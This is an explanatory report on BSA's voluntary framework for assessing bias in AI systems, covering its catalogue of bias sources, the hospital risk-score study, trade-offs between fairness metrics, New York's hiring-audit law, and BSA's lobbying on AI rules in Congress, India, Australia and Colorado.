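# BSA's Framework to Build Trust in AI

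## What is the BSA Framework, and what does it mean by AI bias?

The BSA Framework is a voluntary method for finding and reducing bias in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. BSA published it on 8 June 2021 in a 32-page document, *Confronting Bias*. BSA is the trade association of the enterprise software industry, which sells software to other organisations. It lobbies for the industry in more than 20 markets in the US, Europe and Asia.

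Aaron Cooper, BSA's vice president for global policy, testified to a task force of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) in October of that year. His written statement listed 24 BSA members, including Adobe, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and Workday. A letter that BSA (2026) sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in July lists 44, now including OpenAI, Cohere and Databricks. These companies make money from AI by selling it to other businesses. Cooper's examples were Autodesk, whose design software helped General Motors find a seat bracket 40 per cent lighter than the old one, and Splunk, which sells banks a system for spotting fraudulent transactions. Among the newer members, BSA (2025) described Avalara as selling AI-powered tax compliance and Cohesity as selling AI-powered data security. In BSA's terms, such a company is usually the developer, which designs and builds the system,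 and its customer is the deployer, which adopts and uses it.

BSA wrote the document for both, mainly to help them assess their systems for bias from design through to use. BSA offers it to "organizations of all types" and also suggests secondary uses, such as training staff, drafting contracts with suppliers and tracing the cause of a failure after an incident. Adoption is voluntary, and the document contains no certification scheme. On the day of release, though, BSA (2021) called on governments to make impact assessments compulsory for high-risk uses of AI.

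### Learning from past data

Machine learning derives a rule from examples instead of having a person write it. BSA illustrates this with a system that identifies plants. Developers collect photographs of many species, each labeled with the correct name. A training program compares the model's predictions with those names and repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the error, until it has learned regularities such as leaf patterns and can name the plant in a new photograph. The name is the target variable, which is what the developers want to predict. Features are the properties of each example that the model uses to predict it.

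The same procedure can be applied to people. A lender can train a model on the records of past borrowers, with repayment as the target variable, and use it to score new applicants. But those records also show who got a loan and on what terms, and the training program cannot distinguish facts about creditworthiness from the effects of past discrimination.

BSA recommends risk management, a repeatable process for identifying and reducing risks that runs alongside product development. It contrasts this with "compliance", meaning checking a product against a fixed list of requirements, and cites cybersecurity and privacy as fields where such lists go out of date too quickly. The main tool is the impact assessment, a documented review of whom a system may harm, how badly, and what the organisation has done about it. Environmental and data protection already rely on such reviews. BSA says the effort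 should match the risk. In its view, a system that guesses which fonts a document uses may not need a full assessment, but a system is high-risk and does need one if its use can seriously affect people's access to credit, housing or health care.

### What counts as bias

BSA defines an AI system as biased if it "systematically and unjustifiably" produces worse, unfair or harmful results for people in particular demographic groups. "Systematically" excludes scattered errors that affect everyone alike. The definition covers groups based on characteristics such as race, gender identity, sexual orientation, age, religion and disability.

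The word "unjustifiably" is the difficult part of this definition, because a credit model that gives women lower scores than men on average is not biased if the difference is justified. BSA gives guidance on what counts as a justification only 21 pages later, in its advice on choosing features. There it says developers should use a feature that correlates with a sensitive trait only if the feature has "a strong logical relationship" to the target variable. A credit model may therefore use income, which correlates with gender but also affects a person's ability to repay a loan. It may not use shoe size, which correlates with gender but has nothing to do with repayment.

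Few people would dispute either verdict. The cases in between are harder, and BSA gives an example. It reports research in which owning a Mac or a PC may predict whether a person repays a loan, then calls Mac ownership, which correlates with race, "unrelated to actual credit risk". These statements are consistent only if a feature must both predict the outcome and have some intelligible reason to bear on it. BSA does not say how good that reason must be or who must find it convincing. In practice, the organisation that builds or uses the system decides, within applicable discrimination law, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

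### The eight sources of bias

Bias can enter a system at several points, and the remedy depends on where it entered. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that too often misses women's smiles, and it improves when she adds more photographs of women. Her colleague has a hiring model that rarely rates women as suitable. He also adds more records of women, but nothing changes because the human ratings in his records were already skewed. BSA cites this paper for its own list of eight sources of bias in three phases.

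Four of these biases arise during design. *Problem formulation bias* comes from the question the developers ask. In 2016, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they could predict "criminality" from pictures of faces with close to 90 per cent accuracy. There is no causal support for the premise that a face can reveal a criminal, and better data would not fix that. A less obvious form arises when the target variable is a crude proxy for what the developers want to know.

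*Historical bias* can occur even when the records used to train a system are accurate. A British medical school trained a system to identify good candidates using its past admissions decisions. The school had been rejecting women and racial minorities whose credentials were equal to those of other applicants, and the system reproduced the pattern.

*Sampling bias* occurs when the training data do not match the people the system will serve. When Boston tried to detect potholes automatically with data from a smartphone app, it got a disproportionate number of reports from affluent neighbourhoods, where residents could afford smartphones and data plans. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a perfectly representative dataset will contain few examples from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, so the model will probably be less reliable for that group.

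*Labelling bias* arises when people attach categories to the training data. BSA gives the example of ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labelled images. A system trained on it was more likely to classify pictures of Black people as "wrongdoers" or "offenders".

BSA lists only one source of bias in the development phase, *proxy bias*, in which a feature stands in for a trait that the developers have left out. Laptop brand can stand in for race, for example, so deleting the race column does not guarantee that a model is free of racial bias.

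BSA lists the last three types of bias under deployment. *Deployment bias* arises when the real world differs from a system's training data, either because conditions have changed or because the model fitted its training examples too closely. A system designed and tested for one country may do badly in another with a different population. *Misuse bias* arises when someone uses a system for a purpose its developers did not intend. BSA gives no example, but Suresh and Guttag cite courts that have used tools for predicting future offending to help set the length of sentences. *Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to groups that differ in ways that matter. The risk of complications from diabetes varies across ethnic groups, so a single model may work poorly for some patients. In the extreme case, the trend in the pooled data is the opposite of the trend within each group, which statisticians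 call Simpson's paradox.

The BSA Framework lists aggregation bias under deployment on page 7 but under development on page 16. Development is the better placement, and it matches Suresh and Guttag, who say the bias arises when the model is built. The bias is present before anyone uses the system, so a team working from page 7 would start looking for it too late.

BSA's debt to the two researchers is plain, but it did not simply copy their six categories. The nearest matches are these:

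| BSA's source | Nearest category in Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Measurement, where the target is a poor stand-in |
| Historical | Historical |
| Sampling | Representation |
| Labelling | Measurement |
| Proxy | No direct match |
| Deployment | Representation, where the population has changed |
| Misuse | Deployment |
| Aggregation | Aggregation |
| No match | Evaluation |

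The omission of evaluation bias is a real weakness in BSA's list. This bias arises when the test data are unrepresentative, so that a flawed system scores well. BSA lists the well-known failure of face analysis software on women with darker skin under sampling. Suresh and Guttag agree that the training data were the likely cause, but they also ask why nobody noticed. Such women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of the images in two common benchmark datasets, so failing on them barely lowered a product's score. Elsewhere in the document, BSA does recommend that developers compare error rates across groups. Its list also omits learning bias, a seventh source that the two researchers added in a later version of their scheme. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises learning bias as modelling choices that amplify differences in performance.

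### The hospital algorithm

The best evidence behind the catalogue is a study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) had access that outsiders rarely get to the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, and to the patients' later health records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically for a "high-risk care management" programme, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

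The researchers tested for calibration. A score *R* is unbiased for an outcome *Y* if *E*[*Y* | *R*, Black] = *E*[*Y* | *R*, White], meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. The algorithm roughly passed when *Y* was next year's medical costs, which at the median score were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. It failed badly when *Y* was health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

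Both results come from the developers' decision to make cost the target variable, which was standard in the industry. At the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues trace that gap to barriers that insurance does not remove, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and unequal treatment in the clinic. An algorithm that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs, even though it did not use race as an input. BSA's test for features would not have caught this problem with the target, because past bills and diagnoses have a strong logical relationship to future bills.

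The researchers then simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Doctors had corrected little of this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those actually enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

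BSA explains the mechanism correctly but misdescribes the setting. It describes a system that triaged patients by how likely they were to need "urgent care", a phrase Cooper repeated to Congress. The programme managed complex illness over the long term, so the harm came slowly, as diabetes and high blood pressure went without extra attention. BSA also writes of "minority patients", although the main comparison was between Black and White patients.

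The study's data are more than ten years old, and the manufacturer was already working on a fix when the paper appeared, so the study is no guide to what hospitals use today. Researchers still use it as a test case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses it to examine which risk factors such a model should include, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses it to test a detection method on 1,024 patient records.

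### Why a process and not a rulebook

BSA gives three reasons for managing the risk of bias instead of setting fixed requirements. The first is that fairness depends on context. BSA cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. No system can satisfy all of them at once, so developers must choose the metric that suits the case. The hospital algorithm, for example, was fair when measured by cost but unfair when measured by health. BSA also concludes that eliminating bias is impossible, which does not quite follow. Disagreement over the measure means that nobody can prove a system unbiased to everyone's satisfaction, but a developer may still get very close to eliminating bias by one agreed measure.

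BSA also argues that mitigation involves trade-offs, because helping one group can hurt another or make the system less accurate. In the hospital data, when Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs, the share of all costs accounted for by the top 3 per cent of patients fell from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent. Their share of active chronic conditions rose from 10.5 to 14.8 per cent, and the proportion of them who were Black nearly doubled, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. Whether the model became less accurate depends on whether the programme was meant to find patients with high costs or patients with many chronic conditions.

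BSA's last reason is that bias can arise after deployment, through misuse or a change in population, so tests run before release will not find it.

These are good arguments against a law that prescribes one metric or a single test before sale, but weaker arguments against fixed rules in general. A legislature can require testing by demographic group, or monitoring after release, without prescribing a number. The compulsory impact assessments that BSA asked for would be a rule of this kind.

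### Scope and later revision

BSA defines AI as machine-learning systems that make "predictions or recommendations" from new data. This definition suits credit scoring, hiring and medical risk, but suits chatbots and image generators much less well. BSA's assessment includes a question about what the model should "predict, classify, recommend, rank, or discover". That list doesn't include writing essays, drawing pictures, or taking actions through other software, as AI agents now do.

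BSA does not appear to have revised the document for either. Its web version still has the 2021 definition and only two news items, both from the day of release. A library guide, Ethical AI and Librarianship's *Confronting Bias* (2025), records no update. BSA's list of AI papers and filings, with entries up to August 2026, includes no second edition. BSA has covered newer subjects in separate papers, including one on impact assessments in 2023 and *Best Practices for AI Governance* in 2024. BSA (2026) commented on AI agents in a March filing to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the filing was about security.

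## How does an organisation carry out the assessment, and what is left to its judgement?

BSA bases its method on governance, meaning the policies, procedures and staff through which an organisation manages AI risk, and on an impact assessment of each system. Governance has to come first, because somebody needs the authority to demand an assessment and act on its findings.

### Governance and the decision to assess

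The organisation's policies should state its objectives, its procedures for finding and reducing risks, and the benchmarks for judging whether staff follow them. BSA suggests splitting the work among separate teams. A product team of engineers, data scientists and subject experts builds the system. A compliance team of lawyers and other specialists oversees the impact assessments, and a governance team, ideally led by senior managers, maintains the policies. Staff who find a problem need a clear way to report it to executives. For high-risk systems, the company's leaders should make the "go/no-go" decision themselves.

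Four factors decide whether a system needs a full assessment:

- **Impact on people:** whether the system affects things like access to credit or housing.
- **Context and purpose:** health care, transport and finance call for particular care.
- **Human oversight:** a tool that advises a highly skilled professional is usually less risky than a fully automated one, though a human in the loop does not make a system safe.
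- **Type of data:** data about human characteristics or behaviour call for closer scrutiny.

BSA attaches no scores or weights to these factors. A lender could argue that its loan officers lower the risk by checking every recommendation, and the lender itself would judge whether they do.

A nine-page chart sets out the assessment, following the life of a system. It divides two "functions", impact assessment and risk mitigation, into "categories" of work, and each category into "diagnostic statements", which are the individual actions. Under impact assessment, for example, the category of examining data for bias includes a statement about checking how representative the data are. A comment beside it advises comparing the training data with the population the system will serve.

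### A loan tool, step by step

A hypothetical bank that builds its own tool for screening applications for three-year personal loans is both developer and deployer. The tool controls access to credit, learns from past borrowers' behaviour and automatically rejects the weakest applications, so it needs a full assessment.

At *project conception*, the bank writes down what problem the tool will solve, who will use it and how somebody might misuse it, perhaps by using a score meant only for approvals to set interest rates. It defines the target variable, here whether a borrower repays in full. It lists the groups the tool affects and the likely benefits and harms to each. It chooses its fairness metrics and records why it chose them over others. BSA recommends seeking comments from people of varied backgrounds, if necessary from outside the bank. Senior managers then see the file and decide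 whether to go ahead.

During *data acquisition*, the bank keeps records good enough to recreate the training data, including who collected the data, why, and what is missing. It checks the data for past discrimination and for groups with too few examples. If people labelled the data, it documents who they were and how they worked. To rebalance the data, BSA suggests collecting more or generating synthetic records resembling the under-represented group's. Synthetic records may not help this bank much, because it knows the outcome only for people it lent to. If it used to refuse most applicants from one district, synthetic records based on the few it accepted are a poor guide to those it refused.

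*Model definition* covers the choice of features and the type of model. For each feature that correlates closely with a sensitive trait, the bank must explain its relevance to repayment. Income passes this proxy test, unlike shoe size. A postcode is harder to judge because it may reflect local job losses as well as race. To find these correlations, the bank needs data on race or gender, which it may not hold or may not be allowed to infer. In that case, BSA recommends a broader review by subject experts. It also advises against inscrutable models where both the risk and the potential impact of bias are high.

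For *testing*, the bank documents how it will validate the tool, how often it will revalidate it, and what drop in performance would make it do so early. It measures accuracy and error rates for each demographic group, using the metrics it chose at the start. People who did not work on the tool then review the results.

### The conflict between fairness metrics

Suppose the bank tests its tool on two groups of 100 applicants. In group A 60 people would repay, and in group B 30 would. In both groups the tool approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not.

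| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved and would not repay | 8 | 14 |
| Total approved | 56 | 38 |
| Share of approved who repay | 86% | 63% |

The error rates are equal, so a person who would repay has the same chance of a loan in either group. But group B's approval rate is only 68% of group A's, and repayment rates among those approved also differ between the groups.

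Better tuning cannot remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the share of those people the tool approves, *f* the share of non-repayers it approves, and *v* the share of approved applicants who repay. Approved non-repayers make up *f*(1 − *p*) of the group and approved repayers make up *tp*. Dividing the first by the second gives (1 − *v*)/*v*, and therefore

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

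Chouldechova (2017) used this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to study tools that predict reoffending. If *v* is the same in two groups but *p* differs, *f* and *t* cannot both be the same, unless the tool never approves anyone who would default. Suppose the bank wants 86 per cent of approved applicants in B to repay, as in A, while still approving the same 24 borrowers who would repay. It can then approve only 4 of the 70 who would not, or 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in A.

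*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for tools that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Its three conditions are that a score corresponds to the same true probability in each group, that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who would not repay also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the same share of people in each group would repay (equal base rates). A tool can nearly meet all three only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

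Both papers discuss a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended, so if the rating was equally reliable for both groups, its error rates had to differ between them.

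Testing for equal approval rates would not solve the bank's problem either. A perfect tool would approve 60 people in A and 30 in B, a ratio of 0.5, which looks worse than the flawed tool's 0.68.

BSA asks the bank to choose a metric that suits the system and the law and to document why. It sets no threshold for any metric, and it does not say whether the bank may change its choice after seeing the results. In this example, the bank would find no bias if it compared error rates but a large gap if it compared approval rates. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can only estimate error rates, the one measure on which the groups are equal. It can observe the two measures on which they differ.

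If the bank decides the bias is unacceptable, it can improve the data before training. It can also add a fairness constraint during training, which optimises the model for the chosen metric as well as accuracy. After training, it can adjust the outputs, for example by lowering the cut-off score for group B, although discrimination law may forbid that. Only 30 people in B would repay, so approving 56 would mean lending to at least 26 who would default.

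### Deployment and appeals

Before launch, the bank documents who is responsible for the tool's decisions, how it will detect failures and whether it can safely switch the tool off. BSA recommends monitoring for drift by comparing incoming applications with a statistical profile of the training data. This would catch a change in who applies, but not a recession in which similar people apply and fewer repay. The bank must therefore also track repayment, though results for a three-year loan arrive late.

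Loan officers need training in what the tool can and cannot do. Applicants need a way to report concerns. They also need a way to appeal, because granting or refusing a loan is a consequential decision. BSA does not say who should hear an appeal or how quickly. The bank also sets a schedule for auditing the assessment itself and a procedure for retiring the tool if its performance falls too far.

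### Who is responsible when a vendor supplies the tool?

Most organisations do not build their own AI tools, so the work of managing risk is divided between the developer and the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool. BSA says it is impossible to set this division in the abstract, but it offers three typical cases. With a universal model, every customer gets the same fixed product, and the developer is responsible for most of the risk management. With a customisable model, which the deployer can adjust or retrain on its own data, the two share responsibility. They also share it for a bespoke model, which the developer trains for one customer on that customer's data, but most of the obligations fall on the deployer.

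Suppose a vendor sells employers a universal tool for ranking job applications, and 100 men and 100 women apply to one employer. The tool puts 55 men and 45 women in the top half, so the women's rate is 0.82 times the men's. The employer interviews only the top 20, who are 13 men and 7 women, and the ratio falls to 0.54. The vendor is responsible for most of the risk management, but the employer's cut-off produced much of the gap.

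*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes the wider problem that employers are legally liable for hiring tools they cannot inspect, while vendors know little about how their tools perform in use. Components that seem fair separately can discriminate together, for example when a program that extracts details from CVs feeds another firm's ranking model. The paper reviews existing studies and three laws without testing any tools, so it explains how such failures can happen but not how often.

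BSA says developers should give deployers enough documentation to carry out their own assessment and can, "if necessary", provide a technical environment for testing. An employer with both could find the ratio of 0.54 before rejecting anyone. But the document is voluntary, so the employer has to secure this help in its contract. BSA also does not explain how several developers should divide the work.

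The framework's treatment of the bespoke case suits BSA's members, many of which are vendors. It has a fair basis, because an employer's past hiring decisions are a likely source of bias and the employer knows most about them. But the vendor trains the model and will often have more of the expertise needed to test it.

### Objections and the case for flexibility

A company can follow every step of the framework and keep the results private, though BSA says developers "may wish to" tell the public how they reduce bias. The people who review the test results must not have worked on the system, but they can work for the same company. BSA suggests outside experts mainly where a company's own staff lack diversity or relevant knowledge.

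The most serious objection concerns risks that a company finds but decides to leave in place. BSA asks the company to document why "the risk was deemed acceptable". The invented bank could write that narrowing the gap between A and B would cost too much, and nothing in the framework would rule out that reason.

BSA defends this freedom because AI has too many uses for a single procedure. The conflict between metrics supports this argument, since a law requiring equal approval rates would penalise even a perfectly accurate loan tool. Writing down the reason for a decision also has some value, because BSA expects the file to serve as an audit trail after an incident, and the file could show who knew about a problem and chose to accept it.

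These are good reasons to let companies choose the metric and the depth of the review, but not to let colleagues do the review or to withhold even a summary from the people the system affects. A better argument for privacy is that companies may be more candid in a document that nobody can use against them in court, and experience in New York gives this some support.

### Do assessments and audits reduce bias?

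BSA's document reports no trial of its method, and none of the research described here tested it. The nearest evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023 the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias and to publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

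For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their tools fall under it. Partly for this reason, the researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, but employers may be choosing what to publish. Consumer Reports explains in *New Research* that a bad audit could attract lawsuits, so lawyers may advise a company that ignoring the law is safer than posting a bad audit.

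The published audits are also hard to trust. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of them, dating from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of these, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8, and 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, and 28 per cent if they resembled the other applicants.

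Some audits used invented test data, including applicant scores from a random-number generator. For tools that score candidates, the law requires auditors to count how many in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses, so the hypothetical ranking tool would report a ratio of 0.82 rather than 0.54. Gerchick and colleagues also found 13 audit reports from 2023 that were followed by another in 2024. But the reports often did not show whether the tool had changed, so a better ratio was not evidence that the tool had become fairer.

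Official checks were weak too. The city's enforcement agency examined 32 published audits and found one problem, but the New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026) in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Another firm, WilmerHale (2026), in *Don’t Try This in New York City*, told clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general.

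This evidence applies only partly to the BSA Framework, which also covers a system's purpose, training data and monitoring. A BSA assessment could therefore catch a badly chosen target that a New York audit would miss. But the two share important weaknesses. Both let the organisation judge whether its system needs the full review, and neither sets a pass mark.

Audits have had better results in other cases. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how IBM improved its algorithms and released more diverse training data after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face analysis systems. It also describes how external auditors, given data and documentation by the Dutch student finance agency DUO, exposed discrimination by one of the agency's algorithms. The maker of the hospital algorithm worked on a fix with the outside researchers who had found the bias. These are selected successes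 with no comparison group, so we can't tell from them how often audits lead to improvements. In all three cases, outsiders did the testing and the findings became public, neither of which BSA requires.

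## How has BSA used the framework in lobbying?

When BSA comments on governments' plans for AI, it cites its Framework and sometimes attaches the whole document. It presents the Framework as a sign of its expertise and then asks for rules based on the same method of self-assessment.

### The filings of 2022 and 2023

In January 2022, while the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was preparing an "AI Bill of Rights", BSA (2022) sent it the framework and asked it to encourage companies to assess high-risk systems before deploying them. Seven months earlier, BSA had gone further and called for governments to require such assessments. BSA also asked for a review of whether civil-rights agencies had the powers and money to pursue discrimination by AI, which could have exposed its own members to more enforcement.

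A year later, India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre drafted a voluntary standard for scoring the fairness of AI systems. BSA attached the framework again to its response, *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment and Rating* (2023). It objected to prescribed bias scores, checks before a product goes on sale and certificates from outside auditors, and wanted the centre to "endorse self-assessments instead of third-party audits".

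In June 2023, BSA answered questions from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) about holding AI companies to account. *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* (the title misstates the agency's name) asked for a federal law requiring both developers and deployers to assess high-risk systems before launch, once a year afterwards, and after any material change in a system's purpose or type of input data. The assessments would stay confidential, though regulators could demand them during an investigation. BSA also said New York City's audit law should not be a model for others. It objected to the law's outside audits and to its demographic categories, which differ from those of the federal employment regulator, and argued that publishing selection rates could deter people from applying to the companies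 with the lowest rates.

Australia's government suggested that companies publish the results of their assessments and that outside experts review high-risk uses. BSA opposed both ideas in *Comments on Supporting Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Australia* (July 2023) and recommended that the government draw on the NIST AI RMF and the BSA Framework.

Three requests recur in these filings, although the White House letter only touches on the division of duties. Each would cost BSA's members something and spare them something else:

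| Request | Cost to members | What it spares them |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses only | Duties on software for hiring, lending or health care | Duties on most business software, such as forecasting and cybersecurity tools |
| Internal impact assessments | Staff time, and records that a regulator could demand | Outside access to their systems and data, and publication of bad results |
| Separate duties for developers and deployers | Documentation for customers | Monitoring each customer's use after the sale |

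Assessments would also cost established companies less. As BSA told the NTIA, many already assess privacy risks under state and European law and can adapt that process. A new competitor with no compliance staff would have to create one.

### The argument against outside audits

BSA argues that AI auditing is too immature to be compulsory, with few agreed standards to audit against and no professional body to discipline auditors. It also argues that an audit may require a company to hand over trade secrets and personal data. Some audits in New York relied on randomly generated scores, which supports BSA's concern about audit quality.

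BSA also warned that a company could pick the auditor with the most favourable criteria. But this objection applies even more strongly to BSA's alternative, internal assessment, because the company chooses both the criteria and the assessors. BSA answers that companies can build in several layers of independent review, and that staff will look harder for problems if nobody plans to publish what they find. The second point is plausible, but BSA offered no evidence for it.

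BSA says audits must wait for common standards, but in India it opposed a government attempt to write one. It said standards should be more flexible and come from a consensus of many parties. That preference is reasonable, but it postpones outside audits until those parties agree.

To argue for internal assessments, BSA quoted "a recent report on AI accountability" that called them familiar, practical and future-proof. BSA's footnote credits the report to Access Partnership and Workday, a BSA member that sells human resources software.

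### The law BSA proposed to Congress

In September 2023 BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Espinel (2023), in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, best-practice documents like BSA's had helped the debate but "are not enough, and legislation is needed". She urged Congress not to wait, and proposed a law that would require companies to:

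- set up risk management programmes;
- carry out annual impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI;
- certify publicly that they had done both.

High-risk uses would be those that determine a person's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, health care, insurance or access to public places. Much of this came from the 2021 framework, but the duties would now be compulsory and the assessments would be annual.

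Espinel named no enforcing agency or penalties in her written statement, and she did not ask for outside review. Under the proposal, the public would learn that a company had completed an assessment but not the results.

Espinel was open about the commercial motive, arguing that businesses will adopt AI only if they trust it and that rules would build that trust. She also wanted the United States to have a say in global rules before the European Union finished its AI Act.

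BSA had another reason to prefer Congress. Three months earlier, it had told the NTIA that any national law should override state rules on the same subject, which is known as federal pre-emption. Depending on its wording, such a law could have replaced New York's published audits with private assessments.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Congress did not pass that law, but Colorado took up a similar idea in Senate Bill 24-205. BSA (2024) wrote to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee on 24 April, citing the BSA Framework as the source of its expertise. BSA praised the bill's focus on high-risk uses, its risk management programmes and impact assessments, and its separate duties for developers and deployers. It also welcomed that only the attorney general could enforce the law, with no private right of action (the right of individuals to sue under it).

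The letter also asked for changes, some of which would have weakened the bill considerably. The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), shows how BSA fared:

| What BSA asked for | The act as signed |
|---|---|
| Cover decisions on eligibility, but not on cost or terms | Covers cost and terms as well |
| No duty to report discrimination | Developers and deployers must report it to the attorney general within 90 days |
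| No section on general-purpose AI models | No such section |
| Developers need not explain how a person can monitor a system | They must explain it |
| No broad rulemaking | The attorney general may make rules on most of the duties |

The first request mattered most for the public. Under BSA's wording, a lender that approved men and women at equal rates but charged women more interest could have fallen outside the act.

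The act required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give deployers documentation about training data, limitations and testing, and publish a summary of how they managed the risks. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, performance metrics, discrimination risks and monitoring. Deployers could do the assessment themselves and keep it private, but the attorney general could ask to see it. Most deployers with fewer than 50 staff could avoid the programme and assessment duties if they met conditions such as not training the system on their own data.

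A company that followed the act's procedures was legally presumed to have used reasonable care, but the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

The act used the NIST AI RMF as one of the standards for judging whether a deployer's risk management programme was reasonable, and as part of a defence for companies that broke the act. To use this defence, a company had to discover and cure the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to comply with both the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. The act did not mention the BSA Framework, which could have counted only as one of those other recognised frameworks.

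When the bill passed, BSA published *Colorado AI Bill Requires Continued Work to Implement* (2024). It again praised the assessments and risk programmes, complained that parts of the act did not reflect companies' different roles, and called for a national law. Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, as the National Law Review reported.

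### Critics at the same hearing

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, told the same committee that industry had already influenced the bill too much. The bill drew on Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, which a state working group had helped shape. According to CDT, the working group included four representatives of AI companies and their trade associations but nobody from a trade union or civil-rights organisation. CDT also said that key parts of the Colorado bill matched model legislation from Workday "almost verbatim", and linked to an article in The Record, a news site.

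Culhane (2024) reported for Politico in *BSA's Meghan Pensyl on AI Legislation in CT and CO* that BSA was a member of that working group. So when BSA advised Colorado to stay aligned with Connecticut, it was recommending a bill it had helped shape. CDT did not accuse BSA in its testimony of writing either bill, and Workday's membership does not show that BSA did.

CDT wanted independent assessors with full access to the systems, and a right for consumers and workers to sue. It argued that the attorney general's office had too few staff to enforce the law alone. It also said that vendors had published misleading assessments based on selected data, though it named no examples. CDT got neither demand, but the critics did get some of what they wanted. The final act covered any AI output capable of changing a decision, as CDT had asked, and gave people the main reasons for an adverse decision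 and a chance to appeal.

The Consumer Technology Association, another trade group, opposed the bill outright at the same hearing, citing the cost to smaller companies and the vagueness of "reasonable care". Culhane said that "not all industry groups are trying to kill the bill" and gave BSA as an example. BSA's policy director, Meghan Pensyl, said only that Colorado's version needed "a bit more work", mainly on reporting discrimination to the attorney general.

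### From delay to repeal

BSA kept pressing for changes after the governor signed the act. In September 2024 it presented *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), which included a slide on the BSA Framework, to a state task force. BSA said it appreciated parts of the act, including the impact assessments and the attorney general's exclusive role. It asked for clearer definitions of high-risk AI and substantial modification, and again questioned the reporting duty.

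In August 2025 legislators met in a special session to revise the act. BSA (2025) opposed an amendment to Senate Bill 4, saying that it would extend the rules beyond AI to many other technologies and make compliance uncertain. The legislature used the bill to delay the act from February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

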